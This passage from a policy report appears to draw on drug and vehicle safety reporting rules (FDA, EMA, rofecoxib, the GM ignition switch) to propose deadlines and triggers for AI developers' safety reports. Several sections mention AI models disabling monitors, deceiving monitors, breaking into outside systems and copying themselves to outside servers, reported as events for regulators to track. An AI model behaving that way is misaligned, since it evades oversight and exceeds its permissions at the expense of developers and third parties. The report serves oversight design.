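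The test carries over less well in one respect, because "ordinarily" assumes that the industry has common habits. Drug companies have had decades to form theirs, but AI developers have had only a few years, and they routinely retrain models after bad test results. If every such fix counted as a safety-related change, the regulator would be sent reports of everyday development work. The exclusion for routine updates could prevent this if correcting an unfinished version that nobody uses counted as routine, but postponing a release or cutting off the access of a model already in use did not. A regulator would also need to publish examples, as FDA did with cancer and birth defects. Obvious ones would be a model disabling a monitor or gaining access to systems outside the test.

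AI developers have less excuse than drug companies for calling a finding preliminary. A cancer study in rodents can take two years, but a developer that sees a model tamper with its monitor in 5 runs out of 50 can usually repeat the test several hundred times within days. Repeating the test reduces the statistical doubt but doesn't make an unrealistic scenario more realistic. The regulator would have to give less weight to results from less realistic tests, as FDA does with results from less valid animal models.

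### Signals after a drug is on sale

Once a drug is on sale, regulators receive many reports about individual patients, few of which prove that the drug caused the reported problem. The European Union therefore handles them in stages, set out in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices, Module IX* (2017).

1. **Detection.** A company or regulator notices a possible link between a drug and a reaction, by reading cases or by screening a database statistically.
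2. **Validation.** Reviewers check whether the evidence justifies further analysis. They look at the number and quality of the cases, for example, and whether the product information already covers the risk.
3. **Confirmation.** A regulator responsible for that drug decides whether the EU's drug safety committee should take up the signal.
4. **Assessment.** The committee weighs all the evidence, often after asking the company for more. It may recommend no action, a new warning or something stronger.

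A signal can move from detection to assessment before anyone has shown that the drug caused the reaction. If a company judges that a safety issue needs urgent attention because of its potential impact on patients or on the drug's balance of benefit and risk, it must notify regulators within three working days, without waiting for the stages to finish. The guideline's term for such an issue is an "emerging safety issue".

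FDA publishes potential safety signals before it has determined whether the risks are real. Under a 2007 law, it posts a quarterly list of drugs, each with the possible risk and the status of FDA's review. FDA states that listing a drug does not mean it has concluded that the drug causes the listed risk. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals identified from the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) followed up 603 signals listed from 2008 to 2019. Most of the signals that FDA had resolved led to regulatory action, usually a label change. FDA chose which signals to list and also decided what to do about them, so this is not independent proof that the risks were real. It does suggest that an agency can publish unconfirmed signals for years without filling the list with false alarms.

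The state AI laws put the hardest of these judgments first. The deception clause requires a report only if the developer concludes that the model's behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The European drug system leaves that kind of question for assessment after a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes much the same complaint, arguing that determining whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public often takes more information, which the report is meant to produce.

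A public list of unconfirmed AI signals would be harder to run fairly than FDA's list, which draws mostly on reports from many patients, doctors and companies. An AI list might consist largely of results from the few developers that test most thoroughly, and readers could easily mistake those developers' models for the most dangerous. A regulator can receive signals early without publishing them early, so a legislature could adopt the European stages without a public list like FDA's.

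### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how much the reporting threshold can matter. FDA approved it in May 1999, and it turned out to increase the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Because these are common among older people with arthritis anyway, a report of one patient's heart attack was almost no evidence about the drug, and the problem could be detected only by comparing rates.

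The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier et al., 2000) reported that 0.4% of patients taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, as aspirin does, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. FDA had the results in 2000, discussed them with outside advisers in February 2001, and added them to the drug's label in April 2002.

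APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon from recurring, eventually settled the question. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reported that 46 patients in the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, before the paper appeared. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that rofecoxib had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States.

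Ross and colleagues (2009) then asked how early the company's own trials could have revealed the danger. Their *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data* combined 30 trials with 20,152 patients and recalculated the risk for each point at which new data had become available. The rate ratio below compares the rate of deaths and cardiovascular events on rofecoxib with the rate on placebo. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

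| Data available by | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | VIGOR published the month before |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | FDA reviewing the VIGOR results |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | Label changed |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | Drug withdrawn |

By June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, the excess was statistically significant by the usual threshold. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and several had advised plaintiffs in lawsuits against Merck. A report sent in December 2000 would have been a useful reason to investigate, since the figure at that point was in the right direction, but it would have greatly overstated the effect, as early signals typically do.

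An earlier reporting trigger would have made little difference to how FDA handled the VIGOR results. FDA knew of them within months but did not change the label until 2002, because people disagreed about what the results meant, and a reporting duty does not make a regulator act.

*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses litigation documents to describe how Merck reported deaths in its trials to FDA. In April 2001, Merck's analysts pooled two trials and found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 assigned to placebo. Merck did not promptly give FDA this analysis. In July, it sent one that concentrated on deaths during treatment and showed a much smaller gap, with 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. There are good reasons to use either method, but Merck chose which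 result FDA saw.

The rule FDA adopted in 2010 explicitly covers pooled analyses. A similar duty in 2001 would have given FDA a strong basis for demanding the April analysis within weeks, and the agency would have had it while still deciding what to do about VIGOR. That might have led to a stronger warning or a dedicated heart safety trial.

Even the 2010 rule would not have forced Merck to do the pooled analysis that Ross and colleagues published eight years later. A duty to report findings applies only once someone has made them. An AI developer might run five small tests of whether a model deceives its monitors, see a few failures in each, and treat each test as inconclusive. If nobody combines the results, the developer has nothing to report. A reporting rule for AI therefore has to cover combined results, and the regulator needs another way to obtain the underlying tests.

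### Near misses

The usual argument for collecting near misses is that they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A hospital that collected only reports of major harm would lose nearly all its information about how things go wrong. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm.

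These numbers apply only loosely to AI. The percentages describe just the incidents that hospital staff chose to report. Nurses also know the likely result of a wrong dose, but no one has comparable experience of what follows when a model attacks a neighboring system and a security control stops it. Most important, AI developers can produce failures at will. A company that doubles its test runs will roughly double the number of failures, which changes the ratio of failures to real harm even though the model is the same. A ratio like the hospital's therefore can't be used to predict how many catastrophes to expect from a given number of AI near misses.

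The argument from learning does not depend on the numbers. In 2026, AI models repeatedly broke into systems or took other actions that nobody had requested, and these episodes caused limited damage. According to GovAI, they became public only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Voluntary investigations of some of them identified concrete safety lessons. GovAI wants the more serious near misses to be independently investigated as well as reported. If the law had required reports only after death or injury, there would have been nothing to investigate.

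Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in other industries, and Wei and Heim find a consensus that it should not lead to punishment. But voluntary systems can attract few participants. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined a confidential program that their regulator set up for reporting close calls. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, so if two or three refused to take part, many near misses could go unreported.

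### Whether an event or a finding should trigger a report

Gailmard and colleagues make the best case for requiring reports only after an incident. They argue that a narrow set of severe events leaves companies less discretion, keeps reports consistent and avoids overwhelming the agency. The agency can widen the criteria later. FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors drugs already in use, began with narrow criteria and expanded as its infrastructure matured.

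Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers share much more, including the results of internal and external safety tests, near misses, and evidence that a system can deceive or manipulate people or seek power. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from systems in use, not anticipated risks or near misses.

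The two positions disagree mainly over what should make a report mandatory and urgent, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Gailmard and colleagues include "emergent malicious behavior" among the severe events that should take priority, where there is a clear risk to the public. A model that broke out of a test and attacked another company might qualify even if it injured no one. Kolt and colleagues mostly describe information that developers could share routinely. They do not set a threshold for an urgent report, and their category for deception refers to a system's capability to deceive. NHTSA once proposed a similar routine disclosure, in which vehicle makers would list their internal safety evaluations.

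Gailmard and colleagues are right that companies have more discretion over reporting findings than events, but they still have some over events. A clear definition of what must be reported limits discretion more than the occurrence of an event does. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, facing unclear NHTSA requirements, denied that defects existed or affected safety, in one case before recalling vehicles for the problem NHTSA had raised. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that uncertainty about the EU reporting duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

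A flood of reports is less likely for AI than for drugs or hospitals, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and each would have to make a considered judgment before filing. Even fifty findings a year from each developer would be manageable for a competent technical office, though they might be too many for a state emergency agency with no AI specialists. That is a reason to start with a high threshold for findings or to send the reports to someone else. Arnold and Llerena add that the range of situations requiring a report should depend on how much work the report takes. California's very short form could therefore reasonably apply to many more situations than a demanding one should.

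One proposal is to require a report when the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. The main candidates are unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety measures. This standard captures the purpose of reporting well, but it is a poor legal test by itself because a company would have to guess what officials already believe. The test in the drug reporting rules is easier to apply because it concerns the company's own conduct, and the system card gives a written record of what the company had already disclosed.

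The most serious objection to a trigger based on findings is that it discourages testing. A company that never tests for deception will never have a deception finding to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. Drug sponsors, by contrast, must test extensively to get FDA approval. Most AI developers face no such requirement, so a finding trigger would have to come with a duty to run certain tests. An event trigger has a milder version of the same problem, since a company can also fail to look for events in its logs.

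A common compromise is to require reports of severe events and leave the rest voluntary. In one version, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, reports would be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This would be simple to administer, but it would let companies withhold most of the evidence that required reporting before harm occurs is meant to obtain, because nearly everything that has made AI behavior look dangerous so far would be voluntary to report.

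It would be better to use both triggers, with separate wording for each. A developer would report specified events whether or not they caused harm, including when a model accesses an outside system without authorization or disables a monitor during real work. It would also report any finding, from its own tests or anyone else's, that would ordinarily lead a responsible developer to delay a release, restrict a model's access or strengthen its safeguards. Individual runs of a test designed to provoke the behavior would be exempt, but the test's combined result would not be. As in drug law, a report would not count as an admission that the model was dangerous, and the developer could dispute that it was.

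Under this wording, the Hugging Face break-in would be reportable as an event, however little damage it did. The unusual communications that OpenAI's team reportedly noticed two months earlier are a harder case. They would be reportable if a responsible developer would ordinarily have paused training or tightened the test environment in response. OpenAI's decision to let training continue would not excuse it from reporting, because the test is what a responsible developer would ordinarily do.

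## Setting deadlines on the drug-safety model

California gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. A company that can choose when the count begins can meet almost any deadline, so drug regulators have defined *day zero*, the day the count starts, in detail. Day zero would be harder to define for AI, because evidence of a model's tendency can build up over weeks of testing, whereas a drug company learns of a patient's reaction on a particular date.

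### From a phone call to a report

The main US reporting rule for drugs already on sale is 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*). It gives a company 15 calendar days to report any adverse event that is both serious and unexpected, counted from when the company first receives the information. This kind of report, which covers a single case and is due within days, is called an *expedited report*. FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) explains how companies should handle these cases. It follows an international standard that the EU also uses, in EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025).

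The company first checks whether it has a valid case, which requires an adverse event, a suspect drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. "Identifiable" only means that enough information exists to show that the person is real, so the patient's age or sex will do. A message that "twenty patients experienced" a reaction doesn't count, and neither does a social media username by itself. In such cases, the company must try to get the missing details.

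Day zero is the date when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to establish those four things. The company doesn't have to believe that the drug caused the event. When a doctor or patient volunteers a report, the guidance treats the drug as suspect even if the reporter gives no opinion on the cause. But the company reports cases from an organized study only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

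An event is *serious* if it results in death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It can also be serious if a patient may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. *Unexpected* has much the same meaning as in drug trials, but the company compares the event with the drug's label instead of the brochure.

The table below follows an invented case in 2026. The drug's label lists hepatitis and raised liver enzymes but not hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. The rule gives this as an example of an unexpected reaction because necrosis is more severe than anything on the label.

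| Date | Event | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 2 | A pharmacist tells a sales representative that "a few patients" have had liver trouble | No valid case yet, so the company seeks details |
| Thursday, March 5 | A doctor tells the company's call-center contractor that a 62-year-old woman is in the hospital with hepatic necrosis after taking the drug | Day zero |
| Monday, March 9 | The contractor tells the company | None; the company has 11 days left |
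| Friday, March 20 | Day 15 | First report due |
| Tuesday, March 24 | The hospital sends biopsy results | Day zero for a follow-up report |
| Friday, March 27 | The company corrects a typing error in its first report | None, because it has learned nothing new |
| Wednesday, April 8 | Day 15 after the biopsy results | Follow-up report due |

If the label had listed hepatic necrosis, the company could have waited for its next *periodic report*. US companies file these every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. For a drug approved on January 15, 2025, the next quarterly report would have been due on May 14, ten weeks after the doctor's call. For an older drug with annual reports, the wait could be up to 14 months.

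Other deadlines depend on where the case occurred and how bad it was. EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025) gives the European ones.

| Case | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US, drug on sale, serious and unexpected | 15 days |
| US, drug on sale, any other adverse event | Next quarterly or annual report |
| EU, drug on sale, serious | 15 days |
| EU, drug on sale, not serious | 90 days |
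| US or EU trial, unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 days |
| US or EU trial, other serious and unexpected reaction | 15 days |

### Serious and unexpected behavior

Drug rules define "serious" mostly by what happened to the patient. A reaction counts as life-threatening only if it put the patient at immediate risk as it occurred, not because a more severe form might have been fatal. An AI law that copied this definition would never treat a test result as serious. It would also exclude the model's attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, because the attempt did no damage.

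The clause on patients who may need treatment is a better model. One of its examples is an allergic reaction that closes the airways and needs intensive treatment in an emergency room. The event counts as serious even if the patient recovers without a hospital stay, because treatment may have prevented a worse outcome. For AI, a behavior could count as serious if it might cause grave harm unless a person or a security control stops it. Disabling a monitor or attacking a system outside the test would qualify.

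US rules treat a drug's label as the record of what FDA already knows, so a reaction is "unexpected" if the label doesn't list it. Companies must report a serious unexpected reaction within 15 days, but they can wait months to report one that is on the label. This keeps familiar reactions out of the expedited reports, but it can also delay news that a familiar reaction has become more common. FDA once required companies to send expedited reports when reactions to drugs on sale became more frequent, but it revoked that requirement in 1997.

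A system card could take the place of the label only if developers wrote it precisely. If a card states that the model "may occasionally take actions that users did not intend", a developer could classify a break-in at another company as expected, because almost any misbehavior fits that description. A card is also easier to abuse than a label, because the FDA reviews a drug's label before approving the drug, whereas developers write their own cards.

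Drug regulators have several defenses against vague labels, and most would work for AI:

- A reaction is unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label's description. A card that mentions cheating on programming tests would not cover an attack on the testers' own computers.
- If the label lists a reaction but doesn't state that it can be fatal, a death from that reaction is unexpected. Similarly, a card might list unauthorized access without mentioning damage, and the first case that caused damage would then be news.
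- When the company is unsure, it should treat the reaction as unexpected.

Even a precise card would not be enough if an AI law copied the US rule for drugs on sale, because a developer could wait until a periodic report to disclose a sharp rise in a known behavior. The rule for drug trials is a better model because it still requires urgent reports of higher rates.

The EU avoids much of this difficulty for drugs on sale by requiring companies to report every serious reaction within 15 days, whether or not the label lists it. A company therefore gains no time by writing a vague label. The rule produces many more urgent reports of familiar problems, but this would matter less for AI because so few companies train frontier models. A sensible compromise would require fast reports of a short list of the most dangerous behaviors, whether or not the system card lists them, and use the card to decide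 which other serious behaviors are urgent.

Many models misbehave before they have a card. When a drug trial has no brochure, the sponsor compares a reaction with the risks described in its general plan for the research. An AI developer could similarly file a short list of the behaviors it expected before training or internal use began. Without a list, every serious behavior would count as unexpected.

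### How well companies meet the deadline

Drug companies meet the 15-day deadline most of the time. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined reports that manufacturers had sent to FDA, using data from January 2004 to June 2014 (AJMC, *Serious AEs Go Unreported in Stipulated 15-Day FDA Timeframe*, 2015). Of more than 1.6 million reports, 9.94% were late (Medical Xpress, *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA*, 2015). About a quarter of the 160,383 late reports involved a patient's death.

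Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may have spent longer verifying them, although the rule gives no extra time for this. An AI developer would probably also want to check its most alarming results most carefully, so a deadline for the worst findings has to allow companies to file before they have finished checking.

The study probably understates the problem. It could not count reports that companies never sent, and a company can avoid the 15-day deadline by classifying a serious event as minor. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* mentions warning letters that accused manufacturers of this. It also quotes Rita Redberg, then editor of the journal that published the study, who pointed out that no company had faced disciplinary action for late reports. Given such weak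 enforcement, a 90% on-time rate is fairly good evidence that companies can meet a fixed deadline.

EMA has since begun to check for late reports automatically. In September 2025 it started sending monthly notices to national regulators and to the 20 companies that filed the most reports, and it extended them to all organizations that December. The system counts the days from when the company received its latest information to when EMA's database received the report. If the database rejects a faulty report on day 14 and the company refiles it on day 16, the report is late. But the company enters the start date itself, so automatic checks can't detect that it chose the wrong one.

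Much longer delays happen before a drug company hears anything. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a reaction until FDA received a report of it. For three drugs with reactions that were already known, the median delays ranged from 99 to 125.5 days. For three others with reactions not yet known, the medians ranged from 173 to 327.5 days, but fell to between 16 and 87 days after FDA published warnings. People apparently report faster once they know what to look for, which is a problem for a system meant to discover new dangers.

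Many reactions never reach a regulator, because reporting is voluntary for US doctors. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. In a more recent survey, reported in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, 67% of physicians said they would probably report an adverse event to FDA, but only 49% thought the average physician in their specialty would. The most common reasons for not reporting were not knowing how and not having time.

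Even doctors taking part in a study can be slow to document adverse events. *Reporting of Safety Events during Anti-VEGF Treatment* followed patients receiving the treatment in routine practice and found that at least 57% of adverse events went undocumented for 30 days or more. Paper forms accounted for more than 80% of those delays, while most reports made within two days were electronic.

An AI developer's computers record every run of its own tests, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to report what happened, as a drug company may wait for a doctor. But reporting can still be delayed if nobody reads the records. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem on websites. If a patient describes a reaction on a website the drug company runs, day zero, from which the reporting deadline is counted, is the day of the post, even if no employee has seen it. The company should screen the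 site often enough to meet that deadline. On other websites, day zero is the day the company identifies the case.

Applying the stricter version to every AI record would be unreasonable, since a developer may store millions of runs, too many for anyone to read. But regulators could reasonably require developers to promptly review any record that an automated monitor flags as serious. Otherwise a developer could postpone day zero indefinitely by not opening the alerts.

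### Three possible starting points

In a hypothetical case, a monitor flags a run on Monday, June 1, 2026, in which a model seems to have disabled a security control. Staff read the record on June 3 and reach the same conclusion. By June 12 they have reproduced the behavior in a repeat test. The model goes on sale as planned on June 30, and the company's safety committee formally accepts the finding on July 10.

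| Clock starts with | Day zero | 15-day report due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anomalous run | June 1 | June 16 | Many false alarms |
| Replication | June 12 | June 27 | Rare behavior may not recur, and the company decides when to repeat the test |
| Internal sign-off | July 10 | July 25 | The company controls the date |

Starting the deadline at the first anomalous run is fastest, but an automated flag alone is poor evidence when real misbehavior is rare. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 runs, and 100 of them contain real misbehavior. If it catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten will be correct. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) describes a similar risk in using software to find reportable drug cases, where too many false cases would hide real signals in noise.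 It concludes that people need to review the software's output.

Replication removes many of these errors. However, a model that does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs has about a 74% chance of not doing it in any of the next 300. A developer could run those 300 tests in good faith, not see the behavior again, and wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke. Waiting for replication also gives a company a reason to postpone the second test.

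Starting the clock at internal sign-off should produce the most reliable reports, but it gives the company a lot of control over the deadline. Some drug-law deadlines work this way, including the 15-day deadline for US trials, which starts when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting. *Guidance on pharmacovigilance procedures*, from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives companies three working days to report an emerging safety issue after establishing that they have one. FDA has been inconsistent about when the 15 days start. *IND application reporting*, its web page for trial sponsors, counts them from when the sponsor first receives the information, which could be weeks before the sponsor makes its determination.

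For unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions in trials, the seven days clearly start when the sponsor first receives the information. The most urgent reports therefore have both the shortest deadline and the starting point that is hardest to postpone.

### Failed tests on drugs already sold

Another drug rule covers test results. Companies keep testing samples of a drug after shipping it to check that it stays pure and at the right strength. If a batch fails, eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports* requires the company to send FDA a "field alert report" within three working days of receiving the information, even if no patient has been harmed.

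FDA's *Field Alert Report Submission* (2021) explains how to count the days. If a laboratory working for the company discovers on a Friday that a batch is not sterile, Friday is day zero and the report is due by the close of business on Wednesday. The deadline does not depend on when the company confirms the problem. The company can avoid reporting only if it scientifically invalidates the result within those three working days, for example by confirming a laboratory error.

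An AI rule could use the same distinction between an invalid result and one that merely fails to recur. A developer could invalidate a finding by showing that the monitor had misread the record, or that a fault in the test software had caused the apparent misbehavior. A second batch of runs without the behavior would not invalidate the finding, though it would help show how rare the behavior is.

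Companies have complained about the three-day deadline, and ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked FDA to consider extending it because it might be too short for global manufacturers. The agency has kept the deadline but made the first report easy to file. A company provides whatever it knows at the time, including basic details such as the drug's name and the problem. FDA recommends follow-up reports as the investigation proceeds and a final report giving the root cause and the corrective action.

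The comparison with AI is limited because a drug batch fails when it misses a numerical specification that FDA has already accepted, whereas a developer's staff may disagree about whether a model was deceiving anyone. Field alerts apply only to distributed drugs, and an AI rule could similarly reserve the shortest deadline for models already in use, including those that only the developer's employees use. The developer would then have more time to study an unfinished version that had no access to anything outside the test.

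### A short notice followed by updates

For an AI finding, day zero should usually be the day a person reads the record and recognizes a reportable behavior. That person should be able to identify the model, the behavior, the run in which it occurred and who observed it. These correspond to the four elements of a valid drug case, and requiring them would prevent a vague rumor that "the model sometimes lies" from starting the clock. The clock could still start before anyone had decided how dangerous the behavior is.

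The observer could be an employee or a contractor, as in drug law. If an independent tester such as AISI made the discovery, the developer's day zero would be the day it received the information. Companies that build products on someone else's model need a different arrangement. Under US drug law, a distributor whose name appears on the label can send serious cases to the company that holds the approval within five days instead of reporting them to FDA. These companies could pass serious findings to the model's developer in the same way.

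Whether a single run is enough to report should depend on the behavior. According to eCFR, the rule for drug trials makes this distinction for serious and unexpected reactions. One case can be enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain severe skin reactions. If the event is common among the patients even without the drug, the sponsor needs a combined analysis showing that it occurs more often with the drug. For AI, a model copying itself to an outside server is distinctive enough to report after one confirmed run. False statements are so common that a single one means little, so the report should wait until there is a measured rate.

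Findings based on a rate need their own rule for day zero, because a developer could otherwise delay the deadline by adding runs and saying that the test was unfinished. The simplest solution is to set a threshold in advance. If the developer plans 1,000 runs and has decided to restrict the model after 20 deceptions, the clock should start when staff confirm the 20th, even if only 400 runs are done. Stopping at the threshold can exaggerate the rate, so the developer should finish the planned runs and send the final figure as an update.

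In the June example, the first notice would be due on Monday, June 8, three working days after staff read the record. It could be a few sentences long and say that nobody had yet repeated the test. The results of the repeat runs on June 12 would then start a 15-day period for an update, due by June 27. The regulator would have both before the model went on sale on June 30. With a 15-day clock starting at internal sign-off, the regulator would have received nothing until late July.

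A short deadline would inevitably produce some mistaken notices. European drug companies can formally nullify a report, and EMA leaves these nullifications out of its lateness figures. AI developers should have a similar way to withdraw a notice, with an explanation, so that they don't wait for certainty before filing. The regulator would keep the original, since a company that repeatedly withdrew alarming findings for weak reasons would deserve closer attention.

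A developer should have to report a problem even if it fixes it quickly. A drug company that finds and corrects the cause of a failed batch within three working days must still send the field alert and describe what it did. Likewise, an AI developer that retrained its model over a weekend would still have to report what the earlier version had done, especially if customers had been using it.

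## Collecting routine data, as vehicle makers do

A rule for urgent reports works only if someone at the company recognizes that a case or a test result is serious. Some dangers look trivial in any single case and become clear only when someone examines many cases together, as happened with rofecoxib. Early warning reporting, under which manufacturers have sent NHTSA periodic data since 2003, is meant to reveal such patterns in vehicles. It has run long enough to show which routine data help a regulator and which the regulator can hardly use.

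### What Firestone and Ford knew

Before 2000, several companies held parts of the evidence against Firestone's tires. Firestone had the injury and property damage claims that people filed after treads came off. Ford, which fitted the tires to its Explorer, began replacing them in Saudi Arabia in 1999 and later in other countries. US law didn't require either company to tell NHTSA about the claims or the replacements. The agency had some complaints from drivers, and in 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm had voluntarily told it about 21 tread failures, but it did not open an investigation until May 2000. The US recall followed in August.

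The U.S. Congress' *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000), passed that November, requires a company to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding on a safety campaign abroad if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. The same deadline applies when a foreign government orders the campaign. Under the act, NHTSA also had to write a rule requiring data on deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and could ask for anything else that might help identify defects.

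Congress limited NHTSA's rule in ways that would matter for AI too. The rule can't require a company to keep or submit records of information it doesn't have, so companies don't have to find out more than they already know. NHTSA also can't impose an undue burden, and it must weigh a company's costs against its own ability to use the data. An agency with few analysts therefore has a weaker legal case for demanding more data.

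### What vehicle makers file

Companies that make, import or sell at least 5,000 cars, medium or heavy trucks, motorcycles or trailers a year in the United States must file a full report every quarter. The threshold is 500 for emergency vehicles, 100 for buses and 15,000 for each line of tires, and every maker of child seats must file. Smaller companies report only deaths. The original rule, NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), set the vehicle threshold at 500, and the agency raised it for most categories in 2009.

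About 273 manufacturers file in a typical year, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025). The agency estimates that they spend 51,327 hours a year on their filings, which include reports of foreign recalls and copies of service bulletins. That equals about 25 full-time employees for the entire industry.

For consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers, a company sends only counts, broken down by model, model year and component or condition. Cars have 25 of these components and conditions, such as steering, air bags and fire. A carmaker might report 40 complaints about the steering of its 2024 sedan, but NHTSA can't tell from that number what went wrong in any of the cars.

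Other data describe individual incidents. Companies list each death or injury that someone blames on a possible defect, with the date, the vehicle and the parts that allegedly failed. They also send copies of *field reports*, in which their own staff or fleet operators describe a failure or other problem in a vehicle on the road. The best reports include a technician's analysis, the cause and whether the repair worked. NHTSA received an average of 106,406 copies a year from 2021 to 2023, or about 450 every working day.

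Even so, the copies cover only a small share of field reports, because companies don't have to send the ones that dealers write. Auto Innovators, the US carmakers' trade association, surveyed its members and found that they counted about 1.4 million dealer reports a year from 2018 to 2022. They sent NHTSA copies of about 74,000 other field reports.

The data also arrive late. Death and injury reports are due 60 days after the end of the quarter, so a company that received an injury claim on January 2, 2026 could have waited until May 30 to report it. The crash may have happened years earlier, because the duty to report starts when the company receives a claim or notice, and families often take a long time to sue.

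### After a company decides there is a defect

A separate rule, 49 CFR 573.6, requires a company to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its product has a safety defect. This is much faster than a quarterly report, but the company still controls the date, as it does with any deadline that starts at internal sign-off. NHTSA can argue that the company should have decided sooner, but only after learning enough to make the case.

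Neither this duty nor early warning reporting worked in time when General Motors (GM) sold cars with a faulty ignition switch.

### The GM ignition switch

In several models that GM built between 2003 and 2011, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "run" to "accessory". This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. By June 2015 it had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

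NHTSA had been receiving evidence of the problem since 2003, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General. From 2003 to 2013, GM submitted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. Many presumably had nothing to do with the switch, but some described the fault almost exactly. GM and NHTSA's contractors had filed these under different codes.

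| Date | Event described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's knee hit the keys of a Saturn Ion and the engine shut off, twice at 65 miles per hour | Headlight switch, and "unknown or other" |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder of a Chevrolet Cobalt, which stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM service bulletin warned that the key could turn by accident and cut electrical systems | Steering |
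| May 2007 | A GM employee's knee shut off a Pontiac Solstice several times | Electrical |
| 2007 | A Cobalt crashed with the key in "accessory", its air bags did not open, and someone died | None of the listed components |

Most of these codes are defensible, since a stall looks like an engine problem to the driver and an ignition switch is electrical. But an analyst counting reports by component would have seen a few extra cases under several headings and no pattern. NHTSA had 24 codes for vehicles that may have more than 15,000 parts. When companies asked how to use the codes, the agency's analysts let them decide.

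Reading the documents could have overcome the bad coding. After the fatal Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper concluded in a report that the key had apparently been in "accessory", which kept the air bags from opening. The trooper also mentioned five complaints on NHTSA's own website about Cobalts shutting off. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report in 2007, and neither recorded the link. One of them, an air bag investigator, noted the key's position but blamed the air bags' failure to open on the delay between the car's first and final impacts. NHTSA officials told the auditors that, at the time, they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to open.

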